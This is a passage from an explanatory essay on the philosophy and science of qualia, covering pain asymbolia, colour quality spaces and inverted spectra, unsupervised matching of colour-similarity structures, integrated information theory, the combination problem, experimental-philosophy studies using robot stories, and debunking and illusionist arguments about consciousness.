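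The explanation in terms of brain damage is also disputed. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* reports that no study has replicated the finding of asymbolia after damage to the insula, and that the damage in the original six patients often extended into neighbouring regions. Its own patient had extensive damage to the insula, anterior cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides, but was still aware of the emotional side of pain. *Pain Perception and Modulation* (2025) nevertheless says that damage to the insula can sometimes cause asymbolia, and that damage to the anterior cingulate cortex reduces the unpleasantness of pain but spares the sensation. Both claims could be true of some patients, but the single case shows that damage to those regions isn't enough to remove emotional awareness of pain.

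The philosopher Jennifer Corns thinks that dividing pain into sensation and unpleasantness is too simple. In *The Complex Reality of Pain* (2020), she argues that each pain results from a combination of many mechanisms, including ones involved in attention, emotion and thought, and that the combination varies from one pain to the next. A burnt finger, a migraine and a pain that lasts for years after an injury has healed may have no mechanism in common that explains why they are all pains. She concludes that "pain" is a useful everyday word but a poor category for scientists who want to explain and predict.

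Someone could accept all this and still think that pains have a feeling in common. Corns's evidence mostly concerns what produces pain, and different mechanisms could produce similar feelings. But a throbbing headache doesn't feel much like a paper cut. If she is right, it would be a mistake to assume from one example, such as a pinprick, that every pain has the same parts.

### Which experiences have parts?

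The case that a felt quality has parts is strongest where people can experience each part by itself and also pick it out of the whole. Flavour meets both conditions, and so do musical notes for listeners who have learned to hear the overtones. The other cases are less clear.

| Experience | Best reason to think it has parts | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Flavour | Blocking the nose removes the aroma but not the sweetness | How much each part changes the other |
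| A musical note | People pick out partials, and don't hear ones that are missing | Whether the partials were in the experience before anyone picked them out |
| A mixture of smells | People can identify three or four | Whether they experience the rest at all |
| Orange | It looks reddish and yellowish | Whether it contains those colours or only resembles them |
| Pain | Its unpleasantness can change while its intensity doesn't | Whether unpleasantness is a part, an aspect or a reaction |

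No experiment of this kind can directly compare an experience while someone is analysing it with the same experience while she isn't. To find out whether a listener experiences the octave in a guitar note, researchers have to ask her or give her a task that requires her to listen for it, which may change what she experiences. Failing the task doesn't show that her experience is simple, because it may have parts she can't use or report.

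Brain recordings might help. Suppose the brain activity that normally accompanies hearing the octave by itself also occurred when someone heard the whole note and noticed no octave. Stumpf would take this as a sign that she was experiencing the octave without noticing it. James would say that her brain was responding to the octave without producing a separate sensation. Researchers would have learned what that activity means from people who could report the octave, and they would have to assume it means the same in someone who can't. That assumption might be reasonable, especially if the two recordings were very similar, but the recordings wouldn't prove it.

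## Whether a quality is fixed by its place in a structure

Researchers who study overtones, flavour and pain look for parts inside an experience. Others examine how one quality resembles and differs from the rest. Some of these think that red is simply whatever has a certain place among the colours, closer to orange than to blue and a long way from green. If they are right, red need not have hidden parts or a nature of its own.

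### Elements and wholes

Some people say that simple elements combine into an experience, as atoms combine into a molecule. Others say that the whole experience is more basic than its aspects, which depend on one another so heavily that none of them would be the same on its own. Both groups reject the idea that an experience is just a collection of separate qualities, which hardly anyone accepts.

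Edward Titchener, an English psychologist who worked in the United States, believed that experience is made of elements and tried to count them. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) puts his 1896 total at about 44,000 elementary sensations, including 32,820 visual sensations, 11,600 auditory ones, four tastes, and a few from the skin and the inside of the body. Titchener recognised only one other kind of element, affection, and expected combinations of the two kinds to account for every experience. He assumed that a sensation nobody can divide has no parts, but the fact that people can learn to hear the octave in a guitar note gives reason to doubt this.

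Melodies pose a different problem for Titchener. In 1890 the Austrian philosopher Christian von Ehrenfels pointed out that people recognise a tune in a new key, where every note may be different, while the same notes in another order make a different tune. He concluded that a tune has a quality beyond its notes, and Titchener could have added that quality to his list. Max Wertheimer, Kurt Koffka and Wolfgang Köhler, the founders of Gestalt psychology, went further. They had all studied with Carl Stumpf, but they came to think that the whole helps to determine what its parts are like.

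Hans Wallach, who had trained under Köhler, published a good example in 1948, which Clark describes. Wallach projected a disc of light onto a screen and surrounded it with a ring of light from a second projector. When he made the ring brighter, the disc looked darker, although the light from the disc hadn't changed. He then showed people two discs with rings and asked them to adjust one disc until both looked the same grey. The discs matched when the ratio of the disc's brightness to its ring's brightness was roughly the same for both. So a disc of brightness 10 in a ring of 40 looks about the same grey as a disc of 100 in a ring of 400.

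The grey seems to belong to the disc alone, yet it depends on the surrounding ring. This dependence might only be causal. The ring may change how the visual system responds, and it may then produce a grey that is a separate quality.

Peressini (2017), in *There is Nothing It is Like to See Red*, defends a broader holism. Nagel asked what it is like to be a certain creature, a bat, but philosophers soon began to ask what it is like for a creature to be in a particular state, such as seeing red. Peressini thinks nobody has shown that a creature's experience consists of states that each feel like something. At one moment as he writes, for example, he sees a green wall, feels a piece of apple stuck between two teeth, and half expects a fly to land on his arm again, while his worry about how little time he has left gives all of this a slight sense of hurry.

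Peressini compares consciousness with biological fitness. You can't find an animal's fitness by adding up the fitness of its teeth and legs, as you could with their mass, because only whole animals survive and reproduce. When biologists talk about the fitness of a trait, they mean the average fitness of the animals that have it. Similarly, Peressini would say that a person's whole experience has a red aspect, not that it contains a red state that is conscious by itself.

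The comparison with fitness doesn't show that an experience lacks distinct ingredients. A tooth has no fitness of its own, but it does have its own sharpness. Similarly, even if only a whole creature is conscious, the red it sees may still be a distinct ingredient of its experience. Peressini doesn't rule this out. He thinks brain research should decide how an experience divides, rather than philosophers settling it in advance.

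### Arranging qualities by likeness

Researchers build a quality space by placing qualities closer together the more alike they seem. They can start by testing whether people can tell two samples apart. If someone can't tell sample A from B, or B from C, but can tell A from C, then B belongs between A and C. From many such judgements, researchers can work out how many dimensions the space needs. For coloured lights in a laboratory, three are enough: hue, saturation and brightness. Brown is missing from that space because a thing looks brown only next to something brighter, and the experimenters have removed the surroundings.

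*Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context* (2024) lists shapes for other senses: a helix for pitch, a tetrahedron for taste and a prism for smell. The prism comes from the psychologist Hans Henning, who assumed in 1916 that there were six pure odours. He based this on descriptions that he and two collaborators produced on a walk through a botanical garden, so his prism is much less well supported than the colour space.

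Clark thinks that a colour's place in such a space is all there is to its quality. Orange is the colour midway between red and yellow, more like either of them than like turquoise, and so on through all its relations. He gives three main reasons:

- *Only the structure is common to everyone.* People disagree about which sample is a pure green, but for all of them pure green has the same place among the other colours.
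- *The likenesses seem necessary.* A colour that resembled blue more than it resembled red couldn't be orange. Clark thinks that if orange were an intrinsic quality, its likeness to red would be an accident.
- *The senses work by comparison.* A cone cell that responds best to light of 430 nanometres may respond half as strongly to light of 480, so doubling the 480 light has the same effect on the cell. The brain can only tell the two lights apart by comparing different types of cone.

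The second reason is the most important, but it is doubtful. A three-metre pole is necessarily longer than a two-metre one, but each pole has its length in itself, and the relation between them follows from those lengths. Orange might likewise resemble red because of what each colour is in itself. The third reason shows that the brain relies on relations to detect colours, but a comparison can have a result that isn't itself a relation.

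Clark also accepts that, on his view, someone who could never see green could never see red. He grants that this sounds false, but says that Hering's theory of opposed colour channels requires it. The evidence for that theory is now mixed.

### When could a swap go unnoticed?

Quality spaces give a precise test for the inverted spectrum. If nobody can ever notice that one person's colours are swapped, the swap must leave every judgement of likeness as it was. Let *d*(*x*, *y*) be the distance between two colours, and let *f* send each colour to the one that replaces it. The swap can go unnoticed only if, for every pair of colours,

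*d*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) = *d*(*x*, *y*)

and *f* moves at least one colour. Mathematicians call a mapping that preserves a structure in this way an automorphism, and *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* (2023) uses automorphisms to tell rival descriptions of experience apart.

Six hues can be arranged in a ring, in the order red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple, with neighbours one step apart. The distance between two hues is the number of steps the shorter way round. If each hue is exchanged with the one opposite, red changes places with green, orange with blue, and yellow with purple. This keeps the distance between every pair the same. For example, red and orange were one step apart, and so are their replacements, green and blue. Someone whose colour experiences were swapped in this way would still agree with everyone else about which colours are alike.

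The ring becomes harder to invert as it becomes more lopsided.

| Ring | Steps between neighbours, starting with red and orange | Swaps that pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 11 |
| One gap stretched | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two gaps stretched | 2, 1, 3, 1, 1, 1 | None |

The eleven swaps for the even ring are five rotations and six reflections. Stretching the gap between red and orange leaves only one reflection, which exchanges red with orange, yellow with purple, and green with blue. If the gap between yellow and green then grows to three steps, that reflection fails too. A person with this swap would see yellow things as purple and green things as blue, and purple and blue are only one step apart. She would say that lemons and grass were close in colour, and other people would notice.

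The even ring is also a problem for Clark's own view. Every hue in it has two hues one step away, two at two steps and one at three. If a hue were only its pattern of distances from the other hues, red and green would be the same hue. So distances can distinguish colours only if the space is asymmetrical.

Clark thinks the real colour space is very lopsided. The strongest yellow looks closer to white than the strongest red does. At dawn people begin to see reds and greens before yellows and blues, and in very small patches they can still tell red from green but not yellow from blue. He concludes that a complete swap is conceivable but that other people could detect it.

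That is a good argument against swaps among the familiar colours. But suppose someone sees a set of colours that nobody else has ever seen, in exactly the same lopsided arrangement. She would pass every test, because our colour space maps onto another space of the same shape. Clark would say that her colours are therefore the same as ours. A believer in intrinsic qualia would say they are different, and the symmetry test can't show which view is right.

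### Matching colours without labels

The neuroscientists Naotsugu Tsuchiya and Masafumi Oizumi lead a programme called Qualia Structure, which studies qualities through the relations between them. According to an account of the programme on KAKEN, the Japanese database of funded research, its mathematical basis is the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory. Category theory studies objects through the maps, or arrows, between them. The lemma implies that if two objects have the same pattern of arrows from every object, they are isomorphic, meaning they are alike in every way the theory can express. Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026), in *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, point out that this has practical appeal, because people find it much easier to say how alike two colours look than to describe what one looks like, and the lemma suggests that enough comparisons would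 provide that description.

The lemma requires a complete set of objects and a rule for combining arrows. For distances, the rule is that going from *x* to *z* directly is never longer than going through *y*:

*d*(*x*, *z*) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) + *d*(*y*, *z*)

Judgements of likeness don't always obey this. In an example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, Jamaica is like Cuba and Cuba is like Russia, but Jamaica isn't at all like Russia. If the colours do obey it, the lemma amounts to the simple fact that two colours *a* and *b* are the same if they are equally far from every colour *x*. Since *x* can be *a* itself, *d*(*a*, *b*) = *d*(*a*, *a*) = 0, and colours with no distance between them are the same colour.

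This shows that no two colours can share all their distances to the *same* set of colours. It doesn't help us compare colours between people, because we would first need to know which of your colours is the same as which of mine.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, tried to compare people without assuming this. They showed pairs drawn from 93 colours online to 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 colour-blind people, most of them probably red-green colour-blind. Each person judged at most 162 of the 4,371 possible pairs, which include each colour paired with itself, so the researchers pooled the answers of groups of 128 people and worked out one set of distances for each group.

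They then removed the colour labels and had a computer match the two sets by their distances alone. If *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colours *i* and *j* in one group, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is how strongly the computer pairs *i* with *k*, the method looks for the pairing that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ

The researchers put the labels back only after the computer had paired the colours, then counted how many it had paired with themselves. They repeated this with 20 random pairs of groups for each comparison.

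| Groups compared | Colour paired with itself | Same colour among the five best candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The failure to match typical with colour-blind groups is surprising because, in one such pair, the two sets of distances had a correlation of 0.66, which most researchers would call substantial. The match probably failed because reds and greens lay close together for the colour-blind group and far apart for the typical group. How alike two colours look is part of what it is like to see them, so this difference is good evidence that the two groups have different experiences.

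The successful matches are harder to interpret. If the distances had been as regular as those of the even ring, several pairings would have fitted equally well, including some that paired reds with greens. The computer usually found the right pairing, so the distances were asymmetrical. But some of that asymmetry may come from the choice of colours. If a set contains more greens than reds, the greens will form a distinctively crowded region even if the underlying space is symmetrical.

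Pooling could also hide people whose colours differ from everyone else's. In a University of Tokyo press release, the team said they couldn't yet say anything about individual differences. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that doing so would take more than 4,000 judgements from each person. According to Closer to Truth's *Tsuchiya's relational approach to consciousness*, Moriguchi and colleagues found that children's colour structure closely resembles that of adults from as early as age three.

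Kawakita and colleagues regard a match between two individuals as necessary for having the same experiences, but stress that even a perfect match wouldn't be sufficient. They give GPT-4 as a counterexample. *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023) had used the same method to match GPT-4's colour judgements with those of people with typical vision, but the team doesn't conclude that GPT-4 sees red. IAI's *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken* raises the same doubt about people, since a philosophical zombie would compare colours exactly as everyone else does without experiencing them.

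### A key, a spoon and a coin

In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman raised a more general objection to defining things by structure alone. He was criticising Bertrand Russell's view that physics gives us knowledge only of the world's structure.

Suppose we know only that there are three qualities and a relation that holds between the first and second and between the second and third, but not between the first and third. Red, orange and yellow fit this description if the relation is being next to each other on the colour ring. A key, a spoon and a coin fit the same pattern if we define a relation that holds between the key and the spoon, between the spoon and the coin, and between no other pair. We can always define such a relation for any three things, so we learn from the description only that there are at least three things.

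The obvious reply is that only some relations count. Clark says he means relations of *qualitative likeness*, which don't hold between a key and a spoon as they do between red and orange. *What is a Mathematical Structure of Conscious Experience?* similarly requires a proposed structure to have a counterpart in experience itself. These restrictions exclude the key and spoon, but they also mean that the description is no longer purely structural. It relies on a relation that we understand because we have experienced it, so someone who has never seen any colours still can't learn from the diagram what red is like.

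### What could be inside red?

Hendren and colleagues offer a different reply to Newman, based on Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory. They agree with the structuralists that every quality is a structure, but they think each quality has an *internal* structure that explains its relations to the others. On their view, red is closer to orange than to blue because of how each is built, much as one pole is longer than another because of the length of each.

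Supporters of the theory start with features they find in every experience, such as being a single whole with distinct contents. They infer that a physical system with corresponding features would be a set of units, such as neurons, that affects itself in a way that the separate effects of its parts can't account for. Groups of units within the set each have a cause and an effect there. These causes and effects, together with their overlaps, make up what supporters call a Φ-structure. The theory identifies an experience with this structure. The amount of structure, Φ, is how much consciousness there is, and its form is what the experience is like.

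Grasso and colleagues illustrate this with the feeling of visual space, which they count as a quality like any other. We can follow their account with a row of units labelled A to G, each connected to its neighbours:

1. *Spots.* The field you see consists of overlapping regions, which the theory calls spots. A spot can be as large as the whole field or as small as the smallest region you can make out. A group of units such as CDE corresponds to one spot.
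2. *Reflexivity.* A spot "points to" itself and so feels like a fixed place. The group CDE has both its cause and its effect among the same units, C, D and E.
3. *Inclusion.* CDE includes smaller spots such as CD, without which it would feel like a point. A larger one such as BCDEF includes it, without which it would feel like the whole field.
4. *Connection.* CDE and DEF overlap on DE, which is also a spot. Without such overlaps, neighbouring spots would be at no definite distance from each other.
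5. *Fusion.* CDE and DEF together make up CDEF, a spot that includes them both and nothing more. Without such spots, space would feel broken up.

Experienced time has the same kinds of relation, but each group has its cause and effect among *different* units. Grasso and colleagues think this gives time its direction.

The account of space has an advantage over a quality space because it describes the parts of a single experience, and readers can check some of them. You can attend to this page, then to its left half, then to one line. Reflexivity is harder to confirm. Few people who hadn't heard of the theory would say that a patch of wall points to itself, and the description may come more from the mathematics than from observation.

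Nobody has given a similar account of colour. Grasso and colleagues expect small groups of densely connected neurons to have structures called kernels, one for each colour, but Hendren and colleagues admit that the colour kernel is "just a placeholder for now". People can't find any parts in red by introspection, and calculating the structure from the neurons takes far too much computing power. Hendren and colleagues propose calculating kernels for a simplified model of the neurons, then checking whether the kernels for red and orange resemble each other as closely as people say the colours do.

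If the theory is right, qualities are intrinsic but not simple. Redness would belong to an experience in itself and still have parts. Dennett thought that being intrinsic seemed to imply being simple, and this theory gives a detailed example of how a quality could be intrinsic without being simple. It also contradicts Clark, who thinks red has no intrinsic nature to explain.

However, the evidence that red has parts is indirect. A brain state can have parts even if the felt quality doesn't, so the theory can infer parts in the quality only by identifying the experience with the causal structure. Supporters hope to justify this identification with their account of space and then extend it to colour. But people can partly see how space divides, while red seems to have no divisions, so success with space wouldn't be strong evidence about red.

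### Objections to the theory

Critics have attacked integrated information theory for what it implies, for how researchers could test it, and for what it explains.

In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson pointed out that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have more Φ than a human brain, even though it would do nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to reject the theory, but intuitions about which systems are conscious may be unreliable.

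The "unfolding argument", which Adrien Doerig and colleagues published in 2019, is more serious. Engineers can replace a network that contains feedback loops with a larger one in which signals travel only forwards and which gives the same output for every input. According to the theory, the first network may be conscious and the second can't be. Yet both would give the same reports, so no experiment that relies on reports could show that the theory was right about them. *Falsification and consciousness* (2020) treats this as part of a general difficulty for theories tested by comparing their predictions with what people say.

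Grasso and colleagues predict that altering the causal structure should alter an experience even when brain activity and behaviour stay comparable. If "behaviour" includes everything a person says, nobody could find out whether this is true. But some of their predictions concern changes that people could report. For example, the theory implies that when someone loses a patch of visual cortex, the space around the blind area should look warped, as if its edges had been sewn together. Researchers are testing this. In an earlier test of the theory, published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium didn't find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that supporters had predicted.

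Peressini objects instead to Tononi's claim that consciousness *is* integrated information, though he thinks the theory may be a promising account of the qualities an experience has. Explaining why someone's experience has a red aspect doesn't explain why she has any experience at all. Tononi would answer that the theory covers both questions, since a system with no Φ has no experience. But that answer assumes that consciousness is integrated information, which is the claim critics want him to justify.

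### A hundred feelings

According to integrated information theory, only the whole system is conscious, so the parts of an experience aren't smaller experiences that belong to other subjects. Some panpsychists, by contrast, think minds are made of smaller minds. Galen Strawson argues that experience could never arise from matter that had none, and concludes that the smallest constituents of matter already have experiences, billions of which somehow make up a person's.

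William James had described this difficulty, which philosophers now call the combination problem, in 1890. However tightly you pack a hundred feelings together, he wrote, each remains "shut in its own skin" and has no access to the others. If a feeling that belonged to the whole group then appeared, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling. The first hundred might cause it, but they wouldn't be its parts, and nobody could deduce it from them. James used similar reasoning to deny that the taste of lemonade contains the tastes of lemon and sugar.

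Goff (2006), in *Experiences Don't Sum*, argues that it is worse than a gap in our understanding. He imagines ten tiny things that each feel slight pain and together make up one big thing that feels severe pain:

1. If the small pains wholly make up the big one, then what it is like to be each small thing is part of what it is like to be the big thing.
2. What it is like to be a small thing is to feel slightly pained.
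3. So the big thing feels slightly pained, whatever else it feels.
4. But the big thing feels severely pained, and not slightly pained.
5. So the small pains don't wholly make up the big one.

The weak point is the third step. Someone who carries ten one-kilogram bags is carrying a one-kilogram bag, but it doesn't follow that her load is light. Similarly, "slightly pained" could mean that a slight pain is present, or that the total pain is slight. The big thing could feel slightly pained in the first sense but not in the second. Goff would answer, following James, that a feeling is exactly as it is felt, so there is no slight pain in the big thing unless the big thing feels it as slight. That answer depends on experiences having no hidden parts, which the panpsychist disputes.

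James's point about separate owners is harder to answer. When you taste a strawberry sweet, the sweetness and the aroma are both yours. A panpsychist needs the experiences of billions of subjects to become the experience of one, and the example of flavour doesn't show how that could happen. Calling both the small and large experiences "experiential" doesn't explain it either.

Strawson could say that the combination happens in a way that introspection can't reveal. Goff's best argument is that Strawson isn't entitled to say this. Strawson relies on something close to revelation, the thesis that introspection reveals what experience is. Without it, experience might turn out to be physical in the ordinary sense, and he would have no need to attribute experiences to particles. But if introspection does reveal what experience is, someone who looks at a plain red wall ought to find the billions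 of small experiences that make up her red, and she finds only red.

Strawson might reply that introspection reveals the nature of experience only "in certain respects", as he put it in 2003, so a red that seems simple could have parts. He would still have to explain why introspection can miss billions of small experiences but couldn't miss the fact that red is an ordinary brain process. Goff later defended panpsychism, so he evidently decided that the problem wasn't fatal.

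## Whether explaining experience needs the concept

Philosophers use the concept of qualia to say what a theory of the mind has to explain, such as the taste of coffee. Some also use it to explain other things, such as why a drinker pulls a face at the first sip. But a concept can describe what needs explaining without being part of the explanation. Astronomers explained why the sun seems to travel across the sky without supposing that it does.

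### Does everyone notice qualia?

Block treats qualia as data, and Schwitzgebel, in his definition, asks readers to pick out the most obvious thing that a pain, a taste and a sudden fear have in common. If that shared feature is obvious, people who have never studied philosophy should notice it too.

Sytsma and Machery (2009), in *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, tested this with stories about a simple robot called Jimmy. In one story, Jimmy has to find a red box among boxes of other colours and put it in front of a door, and does so. In another, the red box gives the robot an electric shock, and it doesn't try to move the box again. Other participants read the same stories about a human. They all answered a question such as "Did Jimmy see red?" on a scale from 1 ("clearly no") to 7 ("clearly yes"). The table shows the average answers, which come from Wyrwa (2022), in *Does the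 Folk Concept of Phenomenal Consciousness Exist?*

| Who answered | Human saw red | Robot saw red | Human felt pain | Robot felt pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without philosophical training | 5.98 | 5.15 | 6.15 | 2.54 |
| Philosophers | 5.90 | 3.48 | 6.44 | 2.02 |

Philosophers tended to deny that the robot saw red or felt pain, as we would expect if they think of both as experiences. Other people thought it saw red but didn't feel pain. Sytsma and Machery concluded that ordinary people don't share the philosophers' concept of experience. But the philosophers disagreed about red. Their average answer was only half a point below the middle of the scale, and their answers varied so widely (a standard deviation of 1.94) that some of them must have said the robot did see red.

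Later studies have found the same pattern, but many critics think the question was ambiguous. A camera that sorts ripe tomatoes from green ones "sees red" in the sense that it picks up information about colour, and someone can say so without thinking the camera has experiences. Chalmers (2018), in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, says he would have predicted the result, because people are more likely to take "pain" than "see" as a word for a feeling.

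The philosophers Fiala, Arico and Nichols tested this objection by letting people choose from several descriptions, including "detected green" and "saw green". Only 28 per cent said the robot saw green. But only 57 per cent said this of a human who had done the same task, and only half said he had detected green, so something about the choices seems to have discouraged people from picking them. Sytsma, in *The Robots of the Dawn of Experimental Philosophy of Mind*, noticed that some options mentioned a box and others only a colour. When he made them all mention a box, slightly more than half said the robot saw the box.

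Sytsma and Ozdemir (2019), in *No Problem*, asked instead whether the robot "experienced" red, and people answered much as before. That would be good evidence if "experience" made people think of how things feel. But Sytsma and Fischer, in *'Experience', Ordinary and Philosophical*, found that outside academic writing the word mostly refers to knowledge (as in a job advertisement asking for "five years' experience"), sources of knowledge or public events. People asked whether a robot experienced red may therefore not think of how red looks.

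Peressini (2014), in *Blurring Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience*, thought that questions about robots might make sense only to people who already think of robots as having experiences. He therefore began by explaining to participants that an "experiencer" has an inner life, as people do but thermostats and bread machines don't. He found that their idea of experience differed from the philosophers' idea of qualia but supported a notion of qualia as something physical. Wyrwa objects that these participants were using a concept they had just learned, so their answers can't show that they already had it. Sytsma (2018), in *Experiencers and the Ambiguity Objection*, also denies that Peressini's data undermine the original conclusion.

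Wyrwa doesn't accept that conclusion either. Seeing red and feeling pain have plenty in common besides feeling like something. Both happen automatically, for example, and both provide information that may help a creature survive. To find out whether people group mental states by feel, researchers would have to ask about the whole range, including emotions, images, thoughts and states that don't feel like anything. None of the sixteen papers he surveyed did this, so he thinks the question is still open.

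Reuter, in *Experimental Philosophy of Consciousness*, describes a study by Weisman and colleagues that covered a much wider range of mental capacities. Participants rated what a single creature or machine, such as a beetle or a robot, could do or feel. Their answers fell into three groups: pain with hunger and fear, pride with embarrassment, and seeing with remembering and choosing. If people were sorting mental states by whether they feel like anything, seeing should have been grouped with pain.

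Many people also disagree with philosophers about pain. Most experts think nobody can have a pain without feeling it. But when Reuter and Sytsma told participants about wounded soldiers who notice no pain until the battle is over, 70.2 per cent said that such a soldier has pain during the battle but doesn't feel it. In another study, 65 per cent thought a woman who seemed to feel a pain in her ankle might be hallucinating it. Reuter and Sytsma think most people locate pain in the body, not the mind. Sytsma similarly thinks most people regard colours as properties of objects. If so, ordinary opinion about colour is closer to Harman's view than to his opponents'.

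These studies undermine the claim that everybody already has the philosophers' concept of experience, but they don't show that experiences feel like nothing to people without the concept. A child can notice that soup is hot and ice is cold before she has a general concept of temperature. Chalmers thinks most people probably have concepts of particular experiences, such as feeling pain, whether or not they have a general concept of experience. Schwitzgebel could say that what the examples have in common becomes obvious only when someone compares them, which would still give a theory something to explain.

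### What would a quale do?

Suppose a woman sips her coffee and says, "That's bitter." It seems natural to say that she spoke because of how it tasted. But there is an argument that a non-physical quale couldn't have made her speak:

1. Every physical event that has a cause has a physical cause that is enough to produce it.
2. Her speaking is a physical event, and it has a cause.
3. It doesn't have two separate causes that were each enough to produce it, as a death might if two bullets struck at once.
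4. So if the quale is separate from the physical causes, it didn't make her speak.

In 1982 Jackson accepted that qualia have no physical effects. Some dualists instead reject the first step and say that non-physical qualities act on the brain. Physicalists can accept the whole argument because they don't think the quale is separate from what happens in the brain. If the bitter taste is a state of her brain, it can move her lips as other brain states do.

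Physicalists who believe in intrinsic qualia have another problem. In Block's story about swapped colours, red things give Ann and Ben different experiences, but both of them say "red". We can therefore explain why Ann says "red" without knowing which quale she has. The quale may still have caused her to say it. Similarly, a brass key and a steel key of the same shape will both open a lock. When we use the brass key, a piece of brass opens the lock, but the key's shape explains why it fits.

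So the harder a swap of qualia would be to detect, the less the particular quality explains about what people do. Psychologists therefore have little use for intrinsic qualia, though this doesn't prove that there are none. When researchers ask people to match overtones or rate the sweetness of whipped cream, they rely on how things seem to the participants. They don't need to assume that the qualities are intrinsic or could vary while everything people say stayed the same.

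### The debunking argument

If scientists can explain everything people say about qualia without mentioning qualia, we may wonder why we should believe what they say. Chalmers is known for naming the "hard problem", which is to explain why brain processes come with any experience at all. He calls the problem of explaining why people think there is a hard problem the "meta-problem". It should be much easier to solve, because talking and judging are things people do, and scientists know in general how to explain what a system does. He sets out a debunking argument that starts from this idea:

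1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is, those beliefs aren't justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness aren't justified.

The second step is somewhat plausible in everyday cases. Suppose you believe there is a fire because an alarm is ringing, and then learn that the alarm rings every day at noon regardless. You no longer have a reason to believe there is a fire, although there may still be one. Similarly, the argument's conclusion is that nobody has a good reason to believe in consciousness, which is a weaker claim than that consciousness doesn't exist.

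Chalmers thinks that consciousness is real, and he gives three replies. The first is that an experience can be part of a belief about it. When the woman thinks that coffee tastes like *this*, the taste is part of her thought, so nobody could explain the thought without the taste. The second is that she is directly acquainted with the taste, so the justification for her belief doesn't depend on what caused it.

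Someone who doubts that qualia exist won't find these replies convincing, because a zombie would say the same things. Someone who believes she is directly acquainted with her qualia may have evidence that a zombie would not have, but nothing she says will help anyone else check whether she has it.

Chalmers's third reply is better because it doesn't require acquaintance. The reply depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain your belief that there is a table in front of you by describing particles, light and nerve cells, without using the word "table". That wouldn't undermine your belief, because the particles make up the table, and the table caused the belief. An explanation debunks a belief only if the thing the belief is about plays no part in the explanation, under any description.

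That distinction helps some realists more than others. If the taste of coffee is a brain state, then a neuroscientist who describes the brain state has mentioned the taste under another name, and the debunking argument fails. If the taste is a non-physical quality that causes nothing, it has no part in the explanation. People who hold this second view have to appeal to acquaintance, or claim that experiences are parts of beliefs. The debunking argument is therefore strongest against their view, which Jackson held in 1982 and later gave up.

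Chalmers admits that his replies leave some discomfort, and he turns it into another argument. People are inclined to say that experience is special, and zombies would be too. If these inclinations have an explanation independent of consciousness, they could be right only by coincidence. That is hard to believe, so the inclinations are probably wrong.

He thinks the most promising answer is "realizationism", the view that consciousness carries out the processes that make people say they are conscious. On this view, neuroscientists describe how those processes are organized, and consciousness is what carries them out. That would give experience real effects. But something else could have carried out the same processes, so it still seems lucky that consciousness does. Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that only experience could fill some of the roles in these processes, perhaps because pain by its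 nature makes a creature try to avoid it. That would remove the luck, but it would also mean that nothing without experience could work exactly as people do.

A successful debunking also depends on what explains the beliefs. Díaz (2021), in *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, notes that a bad mood is a poor guide to whether an action is wrong, because it has nothing to do with the action. If people find experience puzzling because of something about experience, explaining their puzzlement needn't discredit it. White (2021), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, argues that dualists, physicalists and illusionists can all explain why people find consciousness puzzling, and that we have no way to choose between their accounts.

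It isn't clear how many people are puzzled. In a 2025 survey, *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness*, people answered the same questions about consciousness and digestion. They mostly thought of digestion as physical, but their answers about consciousness were mixed. In a study by Forstmann and Burgmer that Reuter describes, adults imagined a machine making a perfect copy of a hamster. They were less sure that the copy shared the original's mental states, such as being afraid of a particular person, but their ratings fell by only 1.15 points on a seven-point scale and stayed above the midpoint.

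Irvine thinks we should take seriously the possibility that some people don't find consciousness puzzling at all. If they don't, anyone who explains the puzzlement by something that every human brain does would have to say why it affects only some people, or why the others don't report it.

### When an experience only seems to have a feel

Illusionists accept that people seem to have experiences with special felt qualities but deny that they actually have them. Chalmers divides illusionists into two groups. Weak illusionists say that consciousness exists but lacks some of the properties it seems to have, such as being intrinsic or non-physical. Strong illusionists say that phenomenal consciousness doesn't exist.

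Frankish argued in 2012 and again in 2016 that only strong illusionism can dissolve the hard problem. Chalmers agrees. He isn't an illusionist, but says he would be if he were a materialist. Even if we are persuaded that the taste of coffee isn't intrinsic, we can still ask why drinking it tastes of anything. Chalmers thinks the hard problem requires only that there is something it is like to be us, which is close to the minimal concept of qualia.

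Illusionists often say that the brain tracks its own activity using a simplified model. When someone pays attention to the taste of her coffee, the model represents a complicated process as a single, simple quality, and she believes that quality is real. On this view, her experience has only what Frankish called zero qualia.

The philosopher David Armstrong compared the mistake to a stage trick in which a woman wears a black cloth over her head in front of a black background. The audience doesn't see her head, so she seems not to have one. Armstrong thought that people aren't aware that their experiences are brain processes, and so they seem to be aware that their experiences are something else. Similarly, someone who doesn't notice any parts in a taste may think she has noticed that it has none.

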